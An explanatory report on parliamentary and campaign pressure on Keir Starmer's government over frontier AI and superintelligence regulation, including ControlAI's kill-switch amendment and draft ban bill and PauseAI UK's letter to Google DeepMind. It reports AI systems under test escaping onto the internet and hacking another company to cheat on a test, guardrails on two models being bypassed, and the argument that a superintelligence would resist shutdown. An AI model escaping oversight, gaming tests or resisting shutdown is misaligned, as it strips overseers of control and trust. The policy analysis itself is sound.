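# Parliamentary and campaign pressure on Keir Starmer's government over superintelligence and frontier AI risk

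## Labour's promise to regulate the most powerful AI, 2024 to 2026

Keir Starmer was prime minister of the United Kingdom from 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026. Before taking office, his Labour Party promised binding regulation, meaning legal duties backed by penalties, for the few companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence. He left office without having put a bill before Parliament. During his term, two small campaign groups, ControlAI and PauseAI UK, and more than 100 legislators pressed his ministers to keep the promise. Some of them also wanted something Labour had never offered, a law against building machines that people might be unable to control.

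### Frontier AI and the institute that tests it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In June 2026 it included Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would far exceed human abilities across most tasks. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes a continuing debate over whether anyone could build it and whether people could then control it. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that a superintelligent system that did not share human values might act against human survival, and nobody could stop it.

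In December 2025, LabourList published *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, in which a Labour parliamentarian made that case to party members. The parliamentarian argued that even the developers do not know how to control AIs smarter than themselves, and that the heads of the leading companies have compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. The government was more guarded in a House of Lords exchange on 26 January 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, where it called both the definition and the feasibility of superintelligence matters of "ongoing debate".

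The government's main source of knowledge about these systems is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It was the first state body of its kind. Its staff test new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release, but the institute cannot block a release or compel a company to hand over a model. In a written answer of 28 October 2025, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, described the arrangement with developers as "voluntary collaboration" and said the institute had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

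Peers debated AISI's powers on 16 June 2026, in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. One peer replied that the institute had found ways around both models' safety guardrails, including weaknesses that could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked whether the government would now give AISI the legal power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister neither confirmed nor disputed the account of Anthropic's decision. She said that officials had advised companies on their defences and that each sector's regulators were best placed to handle the risks. By then, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw both models.

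### From the manifesto to the King's Speech of 2024

Labour began making its promise in opposition. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said a Labour government would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code". Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data* reported that under his plan companies would have to release all their test data and tell the government what they were testing for.

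Kyle repeated the pledge during the election campaign, speaking to technology executives and investors at London Tech Week on 12 June 2024. "We would legislate to require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data," he said, as Davies (2024) reported in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*. Labour would keep the institute and "put it on a statutory footing", so that an Act of Parliament would establish it and define its job. Kyle presented the plan as a modest step that would write into law the standards companies had already accepted voluntarily, and hold new entrants to them. He did not say which voluntary code he meant. AI companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul only the month before, but Kyle had been talking about a voluntary code since February, so he probably meant the looser promises that companies had been making to governments.

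In its 2024 manifesto, *Change*, Labour promised to make AI safe through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, to ban sexually explicit deepfakes. It did not specify the duties, the regulator or a date, and it did not mention superintelligence there. The sentence comes in a passage headed "Driving innovation", a few lines below promises to clear planning barriers to data centres and to speed up regulators' approvals. The pledge can fairly be read as a promise of a binding law on frontier developers, but not as a promise to stop any particular kind of AI.

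Each session of Parliament opens with a King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation. On 17 July 2024 the King announced that his government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" developers of the most powerful models. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (UK government, 2024), gives the names of planned bills in square brackets after the commitments they would carry out, but no bill is named after the commitment on AI. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called this wording "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto. That seems right, because ministers had undertaken to work towards a law but had not committed to introducing one in that session.

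Nine days later the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), a statement by Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out what the law would do. It would give AISI a permanent statutory remit. It would apply to the small number of companies developing the most powerful models and create no new rules for people and firms that merely use AI. It would concentrate on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today". The department also said it would "shortly" open a consultation, in which a government invites comment on published proposals before it settles a bill. Most of the statement, though, concerned the entrepreneur Matt Clifford's plan to spread AI through the economy.

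### The delay and the renaming of the institute

By February 2025 there was still no bill, and the press was reporting that none would come before the summer. According to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, the bill would have obliged companies to give their models to AISI for testing. That goes further than Kyle's campaign pledge, under which companies would have disclosed the results of their own tests. The government reportedly delayed the bill for fear of a backlash from Donald Trump's new administration.

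It is plausible that Britain delayed the bill to align itself with Trump's hands-off approach to AI, but the evidence is second-hand. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* attributes the explanation to anonymous Labour sources who had spoken to the *Guardian*. TIME repeated it that August, but the reports may all go back to the same conversations. The timing does fit, since the US vice president, JD Vance, had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris in February.

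At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The department did not mention the statutory footing it had promised the previous July. It announced a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies the promised law would presumably have covered.

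The record is mixed on whether the renaming was a retreat from the larger fears about AI. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He was citing the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and he called AISI critical to dealing with such risks.

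Ministers kept promising the law for a while. On 31 March 2025 the junior minister Feryal Clark wrote that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also shows that the consultation had slipped. The department had promised it "shortly" in July 2024, but Clark promised it "in due course".

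By the summer the emphasis had moved. An MP or peer asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark began her reply of 18 July, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". She then said that existing regulators should govern most AI systems at the point of use. Under this approach, known as context-based regulation, there is no general AI law, and each regulator deals with AI in its own field, such as medicine or banking. Read literally, "most" leaves room for a separate law on a few frontier models.

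Narayan gave a similar answer in January 2026, when asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI judged to pose a serious risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that regulation belonged at the point of use, and he cited powers in the laws of particular sectors. This fits the question oddly, because the question was about stopping a model before anyone could use it.

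### The King's Speech of 2026

The parliamentary session that began in July 2024 ended on 29 April 2026, according to Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). The new session was Starmer's chance to bring in the bill. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), which the King read out on 13 May, names 27 bills, on subjects from steel to the removal of peerages. None is an AI bill, and the text does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". However, one of the planned bills, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let firms try out AI products in a controlled setting with fewer of the usual safeguards, according to Figueiredo's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (2026).

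A week later a minister defended the government's record in the Commons by citing existing rules on AI at the point of use, the work of AISI, and new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under its requirements on illegal content. In the exchange, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The 2026 Act is the closest Starmer's government came to passing AI safety legislation. It allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power as of October 2026, according to Rough.

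Starmer's government never published a frontier AI bill, and neither of its King's Speeches named one. On 16 June 2026, less than five weeks before Starmer left office, a peer asked ministers about "the promised AI Bill", and the minister who replied had no bill to offer. In the Commons Library briefing of October 2026, Rough quotes the manifesto commitment and records that the government had not introduced legislation on the subject.

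### How outsiders can press a British government

Labour won a landslide in 2024. A government with a large Commons majority can usually pass the bills it wants and defeat those it opposes, and it controls most of the parliamentary timetable. People outside government have to work through MPs and peers, and most of their methods lead to ministerial statements but do not change the law.

The simplest method is a letter. Constituents and campaigners write to their MPs, and legislators write to ministers or publish open letters. MPs and peers can also put written questions to a department, which produced the answers from Clark and Narayan. Select committees, the cross-party groups that scrutinise each department, can demand explanations. After a safety incident, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to ask whether the government still thought voluntary commitments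 from frontier AI companies were sufficient. Members of the public can start a petition on Parliament's website. Supporters of one petition, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, want AISI to have legal authority to evaluate new models and block dangerous ones. A debate in either House obliges a minister to defend the policy, though it seldom ends in a binding vote.

Two other methods can change the law itself. An MP or peer can propose an amendment to a bill already going through Parliament, if it is close enough to the bill's subject. The government can normally vote the amendment down in the Commons, but ministers sometimes concede a point to get their bill through, especially when the Lords have backed the amendment. A legislator who is not a minister can also introduce a whole bill, called a private member's bill, but few of these become law without government support.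 A typical example is the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), which had its first reading in the Lords, a formality without debate, on 4 March 2025. Parliament's record shows no later stage, and unfinished bills of this kind lapse when the session ends.

The British non-profit ControlAI asks the government to honour the promise of binding regulation, in a statement that more than 100 parliamentarians have supported. Its draft law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would go further and prohibit the development of superintelligence in the United Kingdom.

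The activist group PauseAI UK organised an open letter from 60 parliamentarians to Google DeepMind in August 2025 over the company's safety reporting. Its director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working", and the group asks for "real regulation" instead.

### The change of prime minister

Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, less than six weeks after his second King's Speech. He reportedly resigned because he had lost support among voters and his own MPs. According to the Associated Press's *Starmer announces he'll resign as UK prime minister* (2026), he had struggled to deliver economic growth, repair public services and ease the cost of living, and had damaged himself by making Peter Mandelson ambassador to Washington. Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, triggered the resignation by winning a seat in Parliament the week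 before. Burnham took office on 20 July, according to Global News' *Andy Burnham sworn in as new U.K. prime minister, replacing Keir Starmer* (2026). By the next day his government had announced that it would abolish the technology department and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The AI Security Institute is now also part of the Cabinet Office.

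## ControlAI and the parliamentarians who want a binding law on superintelligence

ControlAI had been briefing legislators for about nineteen months when Starmer announced his resignation in June 2026. Andrea Miotti founded and runs the group, and its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but it asks legislators to sign something much milder.

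### The statement and its signatories

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It distinguishes specialised AI, which helps science, medicine and public services, from superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". Its signatories say that Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems.

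Signing the statement commits a legislator to little. Signatories say that eminent people have taken seriously the possibility that AI might kill everyone, without making that claim themselves. They do not ask for a ban or promise to vote for anything. For a Labour MP, the last paragraph restates the party's own manifesto promise. The boldest claim is that superintelligent systems would compromise security, which the statement predicts without qualification although nobody has built one. The list of names is therefore good evidence of concern and of support for Labour's original promise, but weak evidence of support for outlawing superintelligence.

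Some signatories went further in their own words. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, and Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister, helped lead the campaign when it went to the press in December 2025. Their group warned that superintelligent AI could become "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons", according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Goldsmith complained that governments were far behind the companies even though senior people in AI were "blowing the whistle". Viscount Camrose, a former Conservative AI minister, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, requiring developers to test them and fit them with off switches. His proposal would still let companies build such models.

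In a December 2025 LabourList article on what Labour owed this generation of voters, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed that an AI bill should make it illegal to pursue superintelligence, with AISI as the likely regulator. The law would apply only to the most powerful systems, so specialised and tool-like AI could develop freely.

Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* says the campaign also wanted Starmer to resist American pressure and distance Britain from US opposition to strict rules. If fear of Donald Trump's reaction had delayed the government's bill, only a prime minister willing to displease him was likely to revive it. Miotti put more of the blame on AI companies, which he accused of lobbying to stall regulation while some warned that AI could destroy humanity.

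Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who became one of the campaign's leading voices, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she was worried Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". She wanted serious investment in British AI as well as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. The two aims are compatible, but the statement does not mention investment in British AI, and a legislator could sign it for either reason.

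### How three staff recruited 125 legislators

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. The idea is to draft specific policies, explain the danger to everyone with a part in making the law, and ask each of them to take a public position. In Britain it worked in stages:

1. Staff wrote to legislators they did not know. They started in late 2024 with no parliamentary contacts.
2. They briefed those who replied, one at a time, on the risk of extinction from superintelligence.
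3. They asked each legislator to sign the statement.
4. They published the names, so that support became a public position.
5. They helped supporters to act in Parliament, through debates, amendments and eventually a bill.

The last stage began in January 2026 with two House of Lords debates. In the first, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath led the second, on a moratorium. Both men had signed the statement, but Fairfax's requests went well beyond it.

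Support grew quickly, and more than 100 members of the Commons, the Lords and the three devolved legislatures had signed by 8 December 2025, when Booth (2025) reported the campaign in the *Guardian*. In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, lgonza and a co-author put the total at 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. They also count more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office, and say that about three of the 9 to 15 staff work on Parliament.

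They also report that about 48.5% of the legislators who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. The rate leaves out anyone who signed before a meeting or without one. Even if all 160 meetings had been with new people, that rate would yield only about 78 signatures, so roughly 45 of the 125 must have come by another route. lgonza and the co-author attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to the more than 10,000 constituent emails sent by ControlAI's British subscribers. Some legislators seem to have signed without a briefing, which is consistent with how little the statement asks of them.

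### Was the campaign unusually fast?

The same evaluation ranks ControlAI's work in Parliament "among the fastest and most resource-efficient advocacy campaigns" in recent British politics. Its authors disclosed a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. The figures came largely from ControlAI, whose staff could comment on the draft. The authors concluded that donors should give ControlAI more money, and they published the work partly to invite criticism.

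Their headline rate of about 94 names a year comes from a total of 125 in 16 months, but the campaigns they compare it with did not all count the same groups of people. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained the support of 87 MPs in a year. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, has gained the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers since 2020. About half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs, which is roughly 46, or about 35 a year.

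| Campaign | Supporters counted | Period | All legislators per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 | about 3 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | about 35 | 1 to 2 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10 to 20 |

Counting only MPs, ControlAI gained supporters no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. It does not look especially efficient either, gaining about 12 MPs a year for each member of its parliamentary staff, while the People's Pledge gained between 17 and 29. MPs are the harder test, because they answer to voters and the Commons can usually overrule the Lords. Members of the devolved legislatures have no vote on a bill at Westminster.

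ControlAI's recruitment of 46 MPs is not a record, but it is impressive given where the campaign started. Long campaigns have slow years, so a fairer comparison with Zero Hour would use its first sixteen months. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, polls showing 61% support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask, the Friends of the Earth campaign that led to the Climate Change Act 2008, asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion. ControlAI's subject was much stranger to most legislators. When the campaign began, according to the evaluation, only one sitting legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI.

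### The kill-switch amendment

On 18 March 2026 Sobel tabled an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped him draft it. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Eight of the eleven appear on ControlAI's list of supporters. Including Sobel, about a fifth of the MPs who had signed the statement thus sponsored a specific change in the law.

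UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the text. Ministers could make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in it, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- that something had compromised important computer networks;
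- that an AI system had caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving such an order, and the operator could go to the High Court. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and rehearse using it.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* oversells the clause by presenting it as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence. The wording, which describes systems that can "escape human oversight, and upend international stability", comes at the end of a list of topics for a six-monthly report, and none of the shutdown powers depends on it.

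The clause is also limited to AI systems that a data centre has made available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI systems under test had escaped onto the open internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. That month, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel cited the incident as evidence that governments needed a kill switch. But his clause would seem not to cover a system still under test inside a company, even a British one.

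The Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. On 16 June MPs debated it alongside many other new clauses, on subjects from food supply to electoral registers, as Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows. It evidently did not get into the bill, because in his July article Sobel encouraged the House of Lords to take it forward in the autumn.

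### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

In the same article, Sobel also announced a much larger proposal. He argued that a kill switch had limits because a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He said that no country could wield it as a weapon, and that it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. He quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who had said that the best plan was not to build superintelligence yet. Irving's judgement carries weight because he had worked inside the government's own testing body. But Sobel's prediction is more definite than the evidence allows, since the Hugging Face incident shows only that developers can lose control of systems far weaker than the ones he fears.

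ControlAI had already taken a draft law to Downing Street and invited any sympathetic legislator to introduce it. It published the text on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The group had earlier advertised a "surgical" bill, but the published draft has 42 sections and would reach far into AI research.

ControlAI defines an artificial superintelligence system as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would be a crime to deliberately develop such a system, recklessly risk its development, or deploy or operate one. Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover,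 whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of the model. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they had meant well or had followed a voluntary code such as the Seoul commitments.

Most of the detail concerns what the drafters call precursors, meaning things that would bring superintelligence closer. They come in three kinds, and the draft treats each differently:

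- **Resources.** The first is computing power. Large suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers and report suspicious use.
- **Skills.** There are four: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can exercise it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against material improvements in these skills, for instance by filtering training data.
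- **Accelerants.** The only one named is automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building better AI, and no person approves each important stage in advance. Doing this on purpose would carry the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

The Home Secretary would enforce the law or designate another public body to do so. Inspectors could enter premises and test models. If a precursor skill was approaching a level that endangered national security, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. Starmer's ministers had repeatedly declined to promise such a power when MPs and peers asked about dangerous models.

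None of this would apply to work done wholly abroad, and most of the leading AI companies are American. The draft would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least every six months. Parliament cannot oblige other countries to sign a treaty, and Sobel conceded in his July article that the bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own.

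### Can a law ban a machine that nobody has built?

The definition is difficult to apply because proving that a system could overpower the police and the army would require building and testing it, and by then the ban would have failed. The draft contains no score or threshold that would show sooner whether a system meets the definition.

The drafters' solution is to use precursor skills as a proxy for superintelligence. If a company's work has produced a material improvement in one of the four skills, a court would presume a substantial risk of developing a superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored that risk or continued when a reasonable developer would have stopped. An improvement is material if an expert would call it a meaningful increase in what the system can do. Experts can already judge that, at least for hacking, because AISI and the companies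 test for it.

So the law could work before a superintelligence existed, but only by restricting models that are not superintelligent. Suppose a British firm trains a model to break into computer networks on its own, so that its clients can find their weaknesses before criminals do. Because the firm has set out to improve a precursor skill, the draft counts this as facilitating the development of superintelligence, and the benefit to clients is no defence. On a literal reading, the firm's directors could go to prison for life, although nobody involved had any interest in superintelligence. The OpenAI systems that hacked Hugging Face had already shown this skill.

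Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a parallel US bill, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill's sponsors want to outlaw. The British bill is a separate text, but the objection applies to it too. ControlAI's drafters did include safeguards. The burden on a developer must be proportionate to the risk, and before making rules the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament why they restrict no more than necessary. But these safeguards apply to the rules on precautions and would not protect the firm in the example from prosecution for the main offence.

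Some supporters of the bill might accept this result, since halting progress in autonomous hacking is a small loss if the danger is as great as Sobel believes. But it would mean holding British frontier models at roughly their present level in four areas. The statement distinguishes useful specialised AI from superintelligence, which would lead a signatory to expect a much smaller demand.

### From introduction to second reading

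Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026, seven weeks after Andy Burnham took office. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that a superintelligence built in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He also borrowed the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, saying "we need to take back control". The government indicated the same day that it would not support the bill, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

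Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the statement, because its signatories asked the prime minister to back a specific bill. Goldsmith, Butler and the Labour MP John McDonnell signed both, but Baroness Benjamin, who signed the letter, is not on ControlAI's list of supporters.

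The Commons listed the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principle, for Friday 13 November, but MPs probably never reached it. Ten Minute Rule bills wait behind others for the few Fridays set aside for private members' bills, and most get no debate. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had sponsored NC12, was due to lead a debate on the risks of advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating such systems, which suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill six days earlier.

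## PauseAI, the letter to Google DeepMind and the London protests

PauseAI UK publicly confronted an AI company and organised street protests, while ControlAI, a much larger group, briefed legislators in private. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. He counted about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. The international body PauseAI Global had provided all the funding, but could continue only until the end of June 2026.

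### The case for a pause

PauseAI UK wants every country to stop developing more powerful frontier AI until someone knows how to make it safe. An international agency would decide when development could resume, and any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system. Countries that feared missing out on the benefits could use the veto to bargain. Miller thinks governments could enforce a pause because so few firms make advanced AI chips, but he leaves drafting treaties to other organisations.

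PauseAI's demand for a pause differs from ControlAI's demand for a ban on superintelligence. A pause would halt work on the next generation of leading models, including ones that nobody expects to overpower a state, but would end once developers could show that the next step was safe.

PauseAI wants legislation because it does not trust AI companies to keep the promises they have already made. Before a protest in June 2025, it conceded that the models of the day were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. But it argued that competition would intensify as models improved, so companies that ignored their promises while the risks were low would be even less likely to keep them later. It therefore wants governments to replace the promises with binding regulation and agree a treaty that covers developers in every country.

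Miller would accept much less in the short term. He thinks the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon would make developers liable for harms their AI enables.

### A letter to Google about a government's policy

On 29 August 2025 the group released PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which its volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask them to sign. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, from London. The signatories accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March. They asked the company to do three things:

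1. define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use;
2. publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models;
3. state, for each model, which government agencies and independent testers took part and when.

The letter put pressure on the government, though it contains no request to ministers or call for a pause. Britain had co-hosted the summit where companies made these promises, and Starmer's ministers were still relying on voluntary cooperation more than a year after promising a law. That policy became harder to defend if a company with a fairly good reputation for safety could break its word without penalty. PauseAI wrote in a background document, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, that it wanted to hold Google accountable partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". Miller told TIME that he had picked Google from among several apparent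 offenders because it was close by.

The letter had 60 signatories when TIME reported it, and PauseAI UK later listed 63. Of those, 14 were MPs and 22 sat in the House of Lords, including the bishops of Oxford and Leeds. The other 27 were members of the devolved legislatures, ten each in Scotland and Northern Ireland and seven in Wales. The signatories came from an impressive range of more than ten parties, but ministers had little to fear from them in a Commons vote. Only three of the MPs were Labour: Rosena Allin-Khan, Lee Barron and Yasmin Qureshi. Another eight made up the entire Green and Plaid Cymru groups in the Commons.

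### What Google had promised

The commitments date from 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, both misdate the summit to February. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Google. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered promises, and three of them matter here:

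- **Commitment I.** Companies will assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, "including before deploying that model or system". They should also take account, "as appropriate", of their own test results and those of outsiders such as independent testers or their home governments.
- **Commitment VII.** They will "provide public transparency" on how they carry out the first six commitments. They may hold back information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society, but should still share it with trusted bodies "as appropriate".
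- **Commitment VIII.** They will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments", take part in assessing the risks of their models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results, and within days offered it to all its free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the company had already run safety tests but had not published a model card because this was an "experimental" release. Six days later Google would not answer *Fortune*'s direct questions about whether AISI had taken part in the testing.

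A short model card followed on 16 April, 22 days after the release, but did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, reporting "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. In it, Google mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. According to Nolan, Google appeared to publish a longer report in late June, but PauseAI noted that none of the reports up to then identified the testers or said whether any government was involved.

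Google did not answer until August, when TIME was preparing its article about the letter. A spokesperson said Google had shared the model with AISI and with outside experts, including the firms Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. AISI had received it only after the public release.

Google maintained that it was keeping its Seoul commitments. It told both publications that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI" as part of their development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The statement is misleading without the date of AISI's access, because a reader would naturally assume that the British government's testers had examined the model before its public release, when they had not.

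### Did Google break a promise?

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher who had graded companies on their safety practices, doubted that it had. He pointed out that a looser pledge in the preamble to the commitments, to "publicly report model or system capabilities", set no deadline. Defenders of the letter replied that people naturally take such a promise to mean reporting by the time of release, since a late report is much less useful. A release-day deadline would be sensible, but the companies did not sign up to one, and it might tempt them to rush their tests. If the deadline had been one month after release, Google would have met it with the short card and missed it by a few days with the fuller document.

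Stein-Perlman accepted that Google might have broken Commitment I, depending on how one reads it. The letter's defenders argued that the late report suggested weak testing before release, and that if even AISI had no early access, probably no other outsider did. Both inferences are plausible, but Google said it had tested the model before release, and a company can test first and write up the results later. The duty to consider outside results applies only "as appropriate", and the text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it is headquartered. Google signed as a whole company, so its home government was the US government, and Commitment I did not clearly entitle AISI to anything. PauseAI itself accused Google only of violating the "spirit" of this commitment.

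The signatories also quoted Commitment VII's promise of "public transparency". For three weeks, anyone could use the model while Google had no public safety report, which is hard to call transparent. But this commitment sets no deadline either, and Google had published its evaluations by the end of April.

The strongest charge concerns Commitment VIII, under which Google had promised to explain whether and how governments took part in assessing its models. A journalist asked about this on 9 April, and the company did not answer. It then published a model card, an update and a longer report without the information, which it gave to TIME about five months after the release. Declining to answer a direct question is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain, although Google could argue that Commitment VIII has no deadline and does not expressly require a separate explanation for every model.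 After reading PauseAI's account, Stein-Perlman agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied over Gemini 2.5. He added that perhaps he just did not care much about these commitments. In his view, most of the risk came from models that companies were using internally, which a rule about public releases would not cover.

He had also objected that other companies did far worse, naming Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. There was evidence for this. When the letter came out, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and Nolan described Meta's model card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's. OpenAI had taken the same 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and issued none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. Google could not have used that excuse, because it had said Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals by "meaningful margins".

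It was therefore somewhat unfair to single out Google. But the same evidence supports PauseAI UK's larger argument, because each company that fell short weakens the case for relying on companies' promises. The signatories' requests were also practical. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares companies' safety practices, listed AISI among the outside bodies that tested OpenAI's models before release. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and the strength of the safeguards. At least one of OpenAI's outside testers had continuous access for more than two weeks.

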